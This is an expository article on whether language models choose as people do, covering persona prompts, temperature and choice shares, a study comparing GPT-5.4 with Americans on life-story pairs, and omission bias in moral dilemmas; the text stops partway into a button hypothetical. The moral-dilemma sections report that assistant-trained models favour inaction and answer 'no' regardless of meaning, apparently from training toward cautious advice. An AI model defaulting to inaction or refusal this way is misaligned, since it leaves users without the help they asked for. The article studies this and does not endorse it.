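# Do Language Models Make the Choices People Make? Persona Scenarios, Framing and What the Percentages Mean

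## What it means for a model to make the choice a person makes

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a description of a person and a decision that person faces, it will write a choice, which researchers can compare with the choices people make. Some do this to test a survey before paying human respondents, others to learn how the models themselves tend to choose. Most results are percentages, and the same percentage can mean different things depending on how the researchers produced it and what they compared it with.

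In an invented case, Ines Duarte, 46, has run her family's bakery in a small port town since her father's stroke. A hotel group offers to buy the building. The money would clear her debts and pay for the architecture degree she gave up at 20, but her two employees, both close to retirement, would lose their jobs. By Friday, she must decide whether to sell (option A) or keep the bakery (option B).

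Friday is the decision point, when the character must choose between stated options. Ines, with her age and her history, is the persona. The persona prompt is the text that assigns her to the model ("You are Ines Duarte, 46...") and comes before the question. The model's default is the choice the same model makes when a researcher leaves Ines out but keeps the offer, the debts and the two employees. If the model sells the bakery both with and without Ines, there is no evidence that her biography affected its choice. The human baseline is what people answer when they read the same scenario.

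### From probabilities to a choice

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In a process called sampling, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares this to rolling an enormous die on which more likely words occupy more sides. The same prompt can therefore produce answer A on one run and answer B on the next.

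A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the model gives A 97% and B 3% at temperature 1. At temperature 2, the share for A drops to about 85%, and at 0.5 it rises to 99.9%. Because the share changes with temperature even when Ines and the model stay the same, a percentage reported without its temperature is hard to interpret.

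Training also affects how closely a model's choices match people's. A pretrained model has only learned to continue text, from a huge body of writing by many authors. Developers then usually train it further, on instructions and human ratings, until it answers as an assistant. Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, argue that this second stage replaces many human voices with a single helpful one, so they used pretrained models. But a pretrained model may not give a usable answer to a two-option question. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, found that the effect of assistant training is more mixed. They tested 45 models on 20 sets of human data, and assistant training improved the match with human answers on questions where people largely agree but worsened it where people divide. This is a reason to expect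 a worse match on a dilemma like Ines's, which ought to divide people.

### How researchers came to use models as respondents

The practice took shape in 2022 and 2023. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced a method they named silicon sampling. They wrote a first-person backstory for each real respondent in a long-running American election survey and had OpenAI's GPT-3 complete a sentence about how that person voted. The model's average probability of a Trump vote in 2016 was 0.432, compared with 0.477 among the respondents. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) re-ran four classic studies, including Milgram's obedience experiment, with simulated participants who differed only in surname and title. Recent models reproduced three of the findings. The fourth study asked for numerical estimates, and with some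 newer models most simulated participants gave exactly correct values for obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium, which no human crowd would do. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 opinion-poll questions to nine models, with and without a prompt to answer as a member of some group. The prompt brought most models' answers only modestly closer to the group's. The approach spread quickly, and the silicon-sampling paper has been cited more than 1,300 times, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025). In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) counted 75 preprints that had used the method in earnest since January 2023.

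### Three ways to obtain a choice share

The choice share is the percentage of runs, or of respondents, that pick a given option. The simplest way to get one from a model is to send Ines's prompt 100 times and count how often each option is picked. Ines is the same in every run, so all the variation comes from the model's random sampling. The human equivalent would be to ask one woman the same question 100 times and wipe her memory after each answer.

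Researchers can also skip the runs and read the answer probabilities directly. Santurkar and colleagues took the probabilities that a model assigned to the letters A, B and so on as the next token, ignored all other tokens and rescaled the letters' probabilities to sum to one. As Aher and colleagues point out, these figures equal the fractions that infinitely many runs would produce, so one query can replace thousands of runs. This works only if the letter is the first thing the model writes. If the model reasons before it answers, the reasoning differs from run to run and the letter depends on it. Researchers also need access to the probabilities. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, could read them for two open models but not for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, because the interface they used did not expose them.

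A third approach takes one answer from each of many personas, such as 100 bakery owners who differ in age, politics and debts. Silicon sampling works this way, and Moon and colleagues do the same with model-written life stories instead of lists of traits. The resulting share reflects both the differences between personas and the randomness in sampling each persona's answer. Some studies combine approaches. Lam and colleagues, for example, built personas from 2,012 survey respondents in Singapore and generated 30 sets of answers for each at temperature 1.

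The mixture matters because very different simulated populations can produce the same share. Suppose 60% of 100 personas choose to sell. Perhaps 60 of them would sell every time and 40 never would, or perhaps each has a 60% chance of selling on any run. If all 100 are asked again, everyone in the first population repeats their answer, while only about 52% of the second do. Real people differ from one another in lasting ways, but Bang and colleagues found that popular remedies for uniform answers, such as a higher temperature or an added backstory, make simulated people waver more between runs. On one open model, test-retest reliability under these remedies fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level.

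Asking a model what percentage of people would sell elicits a forecast about people rather than a choice. The forecast often matches human answers better than the model's own choices do. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the exact bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The probabilities on the letters H and T were far from the stated bias, but the models came much closer when they wrote out the percentages or a string of 30 flips. On opinion questions, letter probabilities are usually much more concentrated than human answers, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models matched human distributions more closely when they stated the distribution directly than when researchers built it up from repeated answers.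 A model can therefore estimate accurately how people divide over the bakery and still sell it on nearly every run.

### The majority, the spread and the person

The claim that a model chooses as people do can mean three things. It can mean that the model usually makes the majority's choice. If most people would sell, a model that sells on 55% of runs meets this standard, and so does one that always sells. It can also mean that the model's answers divide in the same proportions as a population's, in which case 55% and 100% are very different results. Or it can mean that the model makes the choice of one particular person or character. If Ines comes from a novel in which she turns the hotel group down, the correct answer is B, regardless of how many readers would have sold.

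A model can match the typical answer for a kind of person more closely than it matches an individual's answer. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in a European survey. Answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated 0.59 with the typical answer for people of that profile, but only 0.28 with the actual person's answer. The participants' own answers correlated 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, so the model's answers were closer to typical than theirs were.

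Numbers for the bakery show how this can happen. Of 100 people who read the scenario, 60 pick A. The model picks A in 97 of 100 runs. Write *p* for the share of people who pick A and *q* for the model's share. If the two choose independently, both pick A with probability *pq* and both pick B with probability (1−*p*)(1−*q*), so

agreement = *pq* + (1−*p*)(1−*q*).

The model and a randomly chosen person agree with probability 0.60 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.594. Two people drawn at random from a large population split 60/40 agree with probability 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52. The model therefore agrees with a person more often than another person does, although its split differs from theirs by 37 percentage points.

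| Who chooses | Share picking A | Agreement with a random person | Error in the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 60% | 52% | 0 points |
| A coin | 50% | 50% | 10 points |
| The model | 97% | 59.4% | 37 points |
| A rule that always picks A | 100% | 60% | 40 points |

With *p* fixed at 0.60, the formula simplifies to 0.40 + 0.20*q*, which rises until *q* = 1. Scoring models by agreement with individuals therefore rewards them for choosing the majority option more often than people do. The rule that always sells beats every other row of the table, even though it contains no information about any individual. There is evidence that a predictor has such information only when its agreement exceeds the value this formula gives, because its choices then vary with people's choices from person to person.

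The same exaggeration scores very badly on measures of spread. A common one, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute gaps between two distributions, which for the bakery gives the 37 points in the table. On the benchmark of Meister and colleagues, a predictor that put all its weight on each group's true most common answer had an average distance of 0.71, which was worse than the 0.36 for one that used no knowledge of the groups and spread its weight evenly over the options. Hu and colleagues use a score that is 100 for a perfect match and zero for the even guess. The model in the bakery example would get minus 270.

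In real survey data, a predictor can be right more than half the time by always choosing the most common answer. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose current version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, compared simulations with the answers of 1,052 American adults. Choosing the sample's most common answer to every question matched 59.3% of individual responses, while a simulation given each person's demographic profile matched 60.4%. Nearly all of the simulation's accuracy was therefore achievable without knowing anything about the individual.

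### The limit set by human inconsistency

We shouldn't expect any predictor to reach 100%, because people don't always give the same answer twice. When Park and colleagues put the same questions to their participants two weeks later, 79.5% of the answers matched, a measure called test-retest agreement. Their best prompted simulation, which drew on a long interview and a survey, reached 72.8%, about 27 points below a perfect score but only about 7 below the participants' own consistency.

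The limit arises because a recorded answer is partly chance. If a woman answers "sell" 85% of the times she is asked the same question, someone who knows her perfectly can do no better than predict "sell" and be right 85% of the time. Two of her own answers will match less often, about 74% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²), because either one could be her less likely answer. People also repeated their choice 74% of the time in an experiment with pairs of life stories, reported in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026).

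A model can sometimes predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them, so test-retest agreement is a benchmark rather than a strict ceiling. If everyone is equally inconsistent, 74% agreement leaves room for a predictor that is right 85% of the time. If instead some people never waver and the rest toss a coin, no predictor can be right more than 74% of the time. The limit for any given question lies somewhere between the two. Bang and colleagues also note that some people will have really changed their minds between the two interviews, in which case the retest understates how reliable their answers were on the day.

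A model's consistency doesn't raise this limit on its accuracy, because the limit comes from people's inconsistency. In the bakery example, two runs of the model match 94% of the time, far more often than two answers from most people would.

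## Choosing between two life stories

A model that usually picks the majority option can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, as the bakery example showed. Abdel Haq and colleagues found this pattern when they gave the same pairs of life stories to a large sample of Americans and to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, and asked which life they would prefer. They also estimated how much of the agreement comes from the model's consistency and how much from a match with what most people want.

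### The stories and the people who read them

The researchers started from 28 template biographies, 14 of women and 14 of men, each three to five paragraphs long. A research assistant had written them by early November 2022, before language models were widely available. Each covers a whole life, including work, family, hobbies and the cause of death. In one sample story, Mia Cassopolis of Knoxville, Tennessee, tours with her brothers in a folk band, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of bacterial meningitis. The two characters in a pair were the same sex, and their typical incomes differed by at most a factor of five.

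The researchers then varied five details at random:

- age at death, from 60 to 90;
- household income, from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the character's occupation;
- year of birth, which followed from the age at death and a year of death between 2000 and 2019;
- a sentence about hardship at work, such as tense arguments in Mia's band, which appeared in one story of every fourth pair on average;
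- a sentence or clause about the character's good health before any final illness, which appeared equally often.

Random variation in the stories, including in how much Mia earns, makes it possible to tell whether readers rejected her life because of the money or because of something else. It also produced 21,270 distinct pairs.

The human answers came from Prolific, an online survey platform, in spring 2025. In the first survey, each person chose between the lives in six pairs. Of the 3,746 people who completed it, 3,050 passed the checks, and most of the rest had spent less than 30 seconds on at least one pair. About four weeks later, 2,162 of those who passed gave usable answers to six more pairs, one of which exactly repeated an earlier pair. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble the adult US population, which left 29,748 choices by 2,907 people.

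Chandra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Large or Long*, registered the survey to estimate how much money people would give up for an extra year of life, not to study AI. Its results were still unpublished when the researchers queried GPT-5.4. A model can look like a better predictor than it is if its training data included the answers, a problem that Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, call training leakage.

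GPT-5.4 received a short persona prompt telling it that it was an adult American, then nearly the same instructions as the human respondents. In the direct version, the researchers supplied the start of the answer ("I prefer the life of the person in Option") and let the model add only the letter A or B. In the reasoned version, the model wrote out its reasoning first. The researchers sent each pair in a separate query at temperature 1. Every prompt included the persona, so the experiment can't show what the model would have chosen without it.

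The task also differs from Ines's decision about the bakery. Readers of Mia's story know how her life turned out, including the illness that killed her, and judge it from outside. They aren't asked to play Mia at 25 and decide whether to leave the band to start a family. The experiment therefore tests which completed lives people and models prefer, rather than what a person in the middle of one would do.

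### How often the choices agree

The researchers report agreement as correlations. Because each story was about equally likely to win, a correlation *r* equals the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement. Since the two rates sum to one,

agreement = (1 + *r*) / 2.

| Two choices about the same pair | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two different people | 0.22 | 61% |
| A person and GPT-5.4, direct | 0.33 | 66% |
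| A person and GPT-5.4, reasoned | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person, four weeks apart | 0.49 | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 asked twice, direct | 0.83 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 asked twice, reasoned | 0.88 | 94% |

Asking GPT-5.4 is therefore a better way to guess which life a stranger will choose than asking another stranger. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports a similar result for judgments of social behaviour, where models predicted the average rating better than nearly all individual people did. This doesn't necessarily mean the models have special insight. One person is a poor guide to another because people answer inconsistently and want different things.

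### From correlations to the majority's preference

Abdel Haq and colleagues separated these explanations in three steps, using only the correlations in the table.

They first estimated how often people answer at random. They assumed that everyone has a settled preference in each pair but, with probability *ν*, answers by tossing a coin. A person's two answers are related only if neither is a coin toss, which has probability (1 − *ν*)². That is also the correlation between the two answers, so a correlation of 0.49 gives *ν* = 0.30. People behave as if they answer at random 30% of the time. Half of those coin tosses land on the life they prefer, so they choose the other life about 15% of the time. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 behaves as if it answers at random 9% of the time without reasoning and 6% with it.

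Next came differences in preference. If noise were the only obstacle, two people would agree as often as one person does with herself. They agree less often, so some of them must want different things. The researchers let the share of people who truly prefer option A vary from pair to pair, following a bell-shaped or U-shaped curve (a symmetric beta distribution) whose shape depends on a single number, *θ*. The smaller *θ* is, the more often people are close to unanimous. The correlation between two people is then

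(1 − *ν*)² / (2*θ* + 1).

For this to equal 0.22, *θ* must be about 0.6. On average, this means 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% prefer the other. Because some answers are random, a survey would record 71% and 29%.

The last step was accuracy. Even if GPT-5.4 always identified the majority's true preference, its choices would not match everyone's. People sometimes answer at random, the model sometimes does too, and a fifth of people disagree with the majority. For the direct version, the highest correlation it could reach is about

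0.70 × 0.91 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.38.

The first two numbers are the shares of people's and the model's answers that are not random, and the term in brackets is the majority's average lead. The actual correlation of 0.33 is 86% of this maximum. With reasoning, the actual correlation is 92% of a maximum of 0.39. The researchers therefore estimate that GPT-5.4 correctly infers the majority's preference in 86 to 92% of pairs.

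The calculation assumes that in the remaining pairs the model settles on one of the two lives at random, and so matches the majority half the time. Its settled choice would therefore match the majority's in about 93 to 96% of all pairs.

These estimates have standard errors of about 12 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a perfect score but also with one below 70%. They also rest on the assumption that the model is equally likely to fail on any pair. If it fails mostly on pairs where people are almost evenly divided, each failure barely lowers the correlation, so the method will undercount failures.

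### What a longer life is worth

Even if people and GPT-5.4 choose the same stories, they may weigh the details differently. To check this, the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each randomized detail changed a story's chance of being chosen when the other details stayed the same. They then divided the effect of longevity by the effect of income to express the value of a longer life in terms of income. Random answers weaken both effects by the same proportion, so the division cancels out their influence.

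In the table below, the responses are multiples of the human response, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Response to income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Response to longevity | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Response to hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Value of longevity in income, compared with people | 44% higher | 126% higher |
| Weight of hardship in income, compared with people | 32% lower | 75% higher |
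| Response to a story's coming first | −5.15 | 1.68 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 valued longevity 44% more than people did and gave hardship 32% less weight. Neither gap was statistically significant at the 5% level, but both came close, so the lack of significance is only weak evidence that the values are equal. With reasoning, both gaps were larger, and the one for longevity was clearly significant. People's responses to good health and year of birth were too uncertain for a useful comparison.

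Reasoning therefore improved the model's predictions of people's choices but made its trade-offs less like theirs. Both can happen because the choice in many pairs doesn't depend on the exact trade-off. If one character earns more and also lives longer, even a model that greatly overvalues longevity will favour the right story on those two details. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that reasoning draws the model towards a story's most noticeable features, while people weigh income against years of life more by intuition. Their published summaries of GPT-5.4's reasoning do read like lists of pros and cons, with a stable marriage and a good income on one side and a hard childhood and an earlier death on the other.

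GPT-4o, an older model, also made trade-offs similar to people's but predicted their choices poorly. The value it placed on longevity was within about 5% of the human value, and the weight it gave to hardship was within 20%, while the correlation between its choices and people's was only 0.28.

The regression also estimates how much everything else in a template is worth in income. For Mia, that includes the music, the boots and never marrying. Across the 28 templates, the values estimated from people's choices accounted for 84% of the variation in the direct version's values and 58% in the reasoned version's. When people valued one template 10% of income above another, the gap averaged about 10% of income for the direct version and about 13% for the reasoned version.

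### The effect of which story comes first

A story's position in the pair should not matter, but it affected the choices of both people and GPT-5.4. Without reasoning, the effect on the model was about five times as large as on people and went in the opposite direction. With reasoning, it was 1.68 times as large and went in the same direction. The researchers report the effect on the model only as a multiple of the human effect, so it is unclear how many of the model's choices changed.

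They had checked for this problem earlier with GPT-4o. It showed almost no overall preference for either position when the stories were labeled A and B, which is partly why they chose those labels. The strong effect in GPT-5.4 shows that the result of such a check on one model may not hold for another. Even in GPT-4o, swapping the order of the stories changed the probability of choosing a given story by about 28 percentage points when the model was nearly undecided, and by 11 when it was confident.

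The order of the stories was random and the regression accounted for it, so order shouldn't distort the average values much. It can still change individual choices, and it can make a model look more consistent than it is, because a model that picks a story for its position will pick it again when the same pair comes back in the same order.

### Adding details about each person

The decomposition also shows how much a predictor could gain from knowing the individual. A predictor that always chose the majority's true preference would match a random respondent's answer about 71% of the time, only slightly more often than GPT-5.4 does. Knowing each person's own preference would raise that to about 85%.

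Abdel Haq and colleagues tried to capture some of this difference. In one version, they told GPT-5.4 the respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another, they added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes, such as how important a long life was to them and whether they would work extra for more pay. Neither version helped much:

| Correlation with the person's choice | Direct | Reasoned |
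|---|---|---|
| No personal details | 0.326 | 0.356 |
| Demographics | 0.330 | 0.360 |
| Demographics and attitudes | 0.356 | 0.331 |

The details did affect the model's choices. Its new choices correlated with its original ones at only 0.59 to 0.72, compared with 0.83 and 0.88 when the researchers asked again without adding details. But the changes rarely brought its choices closer to those of the person it was supposed to represent. The details also made the model less consistent, especially with reasoning, where its test-retest correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.71 when it was given both demographics and attitudes.

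The largest improvement, from 0.326 to 0.356, adds only 1.5 percentage points of agreement. It may come from a smaller effect of story order rather than a more accurate picture of the person. The order effect fell by more than half in the same version, which would tend to improve agreement with anyone.

*Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) found much the same for design preferences, where detailed personas gave very similar results to a generic persona with no features. The life-story results therefore support claims about what most Americans prefer but not about what a particular American prefers, which Abdel Haq and colleagues say their experiment cannot establish. Digital twins, which researchers build from one person's own answers or interview, may do better because they use much more information about that person.

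### Preferences or a better-sounding story?

The researchers' main idea, which they call the revelation conjecture, is that a suitably prompted model's choices contain statistical information about people's preferences. In its weakest form, the model only has to get the direction of those preferences right, for example by choosing more income over less. In its strongest form, the preferences estimated from the model's choices equal those estimated from people's, apart from sampling error. The conjecture doesn't require that the model understand anything or that its answers vary as much as people's.

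They contrast it with the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", the linguist Emily Bender's term for systems that stitch together pieces of language from their training data without reference to meaning. For this experiment, that view implies that GPT-5.4 simply picks the story that sounds more like a good life.

The agreement rates don't show which of these views is right. People tend to prefer lives that sound good, so a model that went only by a story's tone could often agree with them and usually pick the majority's choice. The close match on the 28 templates doesn't settle the question either, because a happier story may both appeal to people and sound better.

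The trade-offs are a stronger test. When the researchers change a character's income or age at death, almost all the wording stays the same, and a general sense of which story sounds happier doesn't determine how much income should make up for dying five years earlier. GPT-5.4 came fairly close to the human trade-offs with reasoning turned off, but not with it on. The researchers also tried six older or smaller models, whose values for longevity ranged from 72% below the human value to 42% above it. They conclude that at least one model reproduces human trade-offs, which is a much weaker claim than saying that models in general do. With eight versions to compare, one could also come close by luck.

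The unpublished survey strengthens the researchers' case, since GPT-5.4 couldn't have copied its results. The model could still have learned from earlier research on what people will give up for a longer life. Even an exact match wouldn't prove that it had found people's real preferences. As the researchers acknowledge, it might be reproducing people's biases.

Choices between hotel rooms give more support to the idea that wording matters. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked three models to book rooms for a user and worked out from their choices how much they valued each feature. The choices made by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B put the value of hotel club access at 1,874 Hong Kong dollars a night, compared with 437 in an earlier study of people. When the researchers removed a clause about breakfast and evening cocktails, the value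 fell to 864. Some of that drop is reasonable, because the clause explained what the club offered. But GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also overvalued the club, which had a long description, and undervalued a harbour view described in only a few words.

The life-story experiment doesn't rule out a similar effect. When the researchers added filler sentences to a pair, they added them to both stories, so they didn't test whether a longer description makes a life more attractive. The sentences about good health come closer to such a test because they appeared in only one story of a pair. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 responded to them 4.7 times as strongly as people did, and with reasoning 3.6 times as strongly, but the human response was too uncertain to show whether people react less.

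## Moral dilemmas answered by people and by models

If Ines does nothing by Friday, the bakery stays open and her two employees keep their jobs. A model may pick this option because it protects the employees, or just because it requires no action. A second version can separate these explanations. In it, Ines has already signed the contract, and the sale will go through on Friday unless she cancels it, so she has to act to protect the employees. Anyone who cares only about the outcome will make the same choice in both versions.

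Psychologists use pairs like this to study omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting. Someone with a strong omission bias would do nothing in both versions, which keeps the bakery in the first and loses it in the second.

Unlike the life-story experiment, studies of moral dilemmas often give the model no persona, so they compare its default answers with people's answers.

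### When altruism means doing nothing

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) put 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1-Instruct. Nine were collective-action problems, which set a person's own interest against the good of a group. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) gives the example of saving water during a drought. The other 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide or expose unethical practices.

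In the collective-action problems, the models were more altruistic than people only when altruism required no action. People chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in a job that one hates but that helps many people.

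If the bakery dilemma followed these averages, the choice shares would look like this:

| Version | People who keep the bakery | Models that keep the bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Ines keeps it by doing nothing | about 50% | about 99% |
| Ines keeps it by cancelling the sale | about 50% | about 50% |

The models lean towards both altruism and inaction. Averaged over both versions, they make the altruistic choice about 75% of the time, 25 points more often than people. Their lean towards inaction is also about 25 points, which is half the difference between the versions. The two leanings add up in the first version, where altruism means doing nothing, so the models appear almost 50 points more altruistic than people. They cancel out in the second, where altruism means acting, so a researcher who used only that version would conclude that the models are as altruistic as people.

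### A stronger preference for inaction

On the 13 moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even where acting might have helped more people. Dolan reports that this held whether or not the action broke a moral rule. Strict obedience to moral rules therefore can't explain the difference. A strictly obedient model would refuse to kill one person to save several, but it would have no reason to avoid an action that breaks no rule.

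Cheung and colleagues then rewrote the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and tested them with 474 new participants. The models again favoured inaction and also tended to answer "no" regardless of what "no" meant, while people's answers stayed fairly stable.

A third study used everyday conflicts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a dispute and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The dilemmas included whether to help a roommate and whether to spend time with a partner or with friends. The models still showed a strong omission bias, but people didn't. The gap therefore isn't limited to the unfamiliar life-and-death cases that philosophers favour.

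### An injured deer in two versions

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, some of them newer, on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car and it lies badly injured on the road. A friend travelling with you knows how to euthanize it humanely.

| | Action version | Omission version |
|---|---|---|
| The friend | waits for your instruction | will go ahead unless you intervene |
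| The question | Will you have your friend euthanize the deer? | Will you stop your friend from euthanizing the deer? |
| If you answer yes | The deer dies quickly | The deer goes on suffering |
| If you answer no | The deer goes on suffering | The deer dies quickly |

A model that prioritizes ending the suffering should answer yes to the first question and no to the second. One that prioritizes not killing the deer should answer no and then yes. Lee and colleagues count two noes as omission bias, because the model declines to act both times even though the outcomes are opposite. They count two yeses as action bias.

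These counts determine how far the choice share moves. Suppose that, across both versions of 100 such pairs, a model declines to act twice in 30 pairs, acts twice in 6, and picks the same outcome twice in the other 64. Those 64 pairs add equally to an outcome's share in each version, so any given outcome is chosen 30 − 6 = 24 percentage points more often when it requires no action. The numbers in this example are roughly the averages for the eight models in the main experiment. The last column below gives the same difference for every model.

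| Model | Acts in neither version | Acts in both versions | Shift towards the outcome that needs no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B (Google) | 55.0% | 0.9% | +54 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 49.1% | 5.0% | +44 |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 45.0% | 2.3% | +43 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 29.8% | 4.6% | +25 |
| GLM-4.6 (Zhipu) | 25.2% | 2.3% | +23 |
| DeepSeek Chat (DeepSeek) | 22.0% | 1.8% | +20 |
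| Qwen3.5 9B (Alibaba) | 27.4% | 8.4% | +19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 17.9% | 0.5% | +17 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (Alibaba) | 16.5% | 1.4% | +15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 11.0% | 4.6% | +6 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 6.0% | 8.7% | −3 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 11.9% | 14.7% | −3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 6.3% | 22.7% | −16 |

Most of the models favour inaction, but by very different amounts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash clearly favours action. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model was less likely to decline to act in both versions of a dilemma. GPT-4o was also one of the four models in the earlier study, but here it shows almost no net preference for inaction. The dilemmas were different, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that a model's omission bias depends on which dilemmas researchers choose.

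Lee and colleagues chose difficult dilemmas. They started with 680 ambiguous scenarios from an earlier benchmark and had GPT-5 rewrite each as a pair of versions, which produced 657 usable pairs. GPT-4.1 mini then answered each pair as five moral philosophers, including a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, and a Kantian, who judges them by universal rules. A pair stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of the philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On the resulting 218 pairs, the eight main models declined to act in both versions 30% of the time on average, compared with about 17% on a random sample of all 657. The percentages in the table are therefore higher than they would be for ambiguous dilemmas in general.

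There was no human sample either. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 18% could be above or below what people would score on the same pairs.

### Inaction or the word "no"

In these pairs, declining to act always means answering "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" whatever the question would appear to have an omission bias. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, avoided this problem by having models use numerical scales to rate how acceptable each option was. Most of the dilemmas came from Cheung and colleagues, and the ten models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

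Huang ranked 18 dilemmas by how strongly the models, on average, favoured the option with the greater overall benefit. Five appear in both an action and an omission version. The two versions rank next to each other in three pairs, two places apart in a fourth, and seven apart in the fifth, which is about an endowment. The omission version ranks higher in two pairs and lower in three. The ranking doesn't show how large the differences are, but a strong, general preference for inaction should have moved the omission versions in the same direction. On this evidence, newer models may have much less omission bias when they rate options than older ones had when they answered yes or no. But Huang changed both the models and the method, so it isn't clear which explains the difference.

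Models also answer differently when they reason first. For their main results, Lee and colleagues required models to answer yes or no without explanation. When they asked the eight main models to think step by step before answering, the average rate of declining to act in both versions fell from 30% to 14%, and the rate of acting in both rose from 6% to 14%. This removed the net shift towards inaction, but the models still contradicted themselves in more than a quarter of pairs.

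Other kinds of reasoning made the bias worse. When the models gave a tentative answer, argued against it and then answered again, they declined to act in both versions 40% of the time. When they gave a tentative answer and then imagined the situation with the default reversed, they did so 57% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that models that commit to "no" early rationalize it afterward. The results fit that explanation, but the prompts also differed in other ways.

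The trolley problem gives another example of a model that favours action. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man into its path. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, for advice 1,000 times on each version. GPT-4o recommended pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and never recommended pushing the man. o1-mini recommended pulling the lever 99.2% of the time and pushing the man 40.1% of the time.

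Neither dilemma had a mirrored version, so GPT-4o's refusal to push the man could reflect a rule against killing rather than a preference for inaction. The comparison also had no human sample. *Human Realignment* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim, 2025) did compare GPT with human subjects on the trolley problem and similar dilemmas, and found a pronounced mismatch between their decisions.

### Did assistant training cause the bias?

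Putting the same dilemma to people and models shows which way they differ and by how much, but not why. To look for a cause, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the pretrained model, a chatbot made by fine-tuning (further training), and Centaur, which was instead fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot showed strong omission bias, while the pretrained model and Centaur did not.

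Centaur was also fine-tuned but didn't show the bias, so the results suggest that the bias came from what Meta trained the chatbot to do, not from fine-tuning in general. Maier told Dolan that it came from aligning the model with what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. One plausible explanation is that people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer cautious advice, so training rewards it for recommending that users leave things as they are, but the experiment didn't test this.

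These results may not hold for other assistants, because all three versions belong to one model family and other developers train their models differently. A pretrained model may also look unbiased because it hasn't understood the question. If its answers were nearly random, it would choose each outcome about half the time in both versions of the question and show no preference for inaction. Centaur learned from human choices, and people show this bias only weakly, so its absence from Centaur's answers is less surprising.

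### The red and blue buttons

A question from spring 2026 shows how easily models can appear to agree with people. For its *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), YouGov asked half of a sample of 1,112 US adult citizens to imagine that everyone in the world must privately press a red or a blue button. If more than 50% press blue, everyone survives. If less than 50% do, only those who pressed red survive.

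Pressing red guarantees your own survival, and if everyone pressed it, nobody would die. But some people will probably press blue, and they will live only if enough others do too. The other half of the sample answered the same question with yellow in place of blue and purple in place of red, to check whether the colours mattered.

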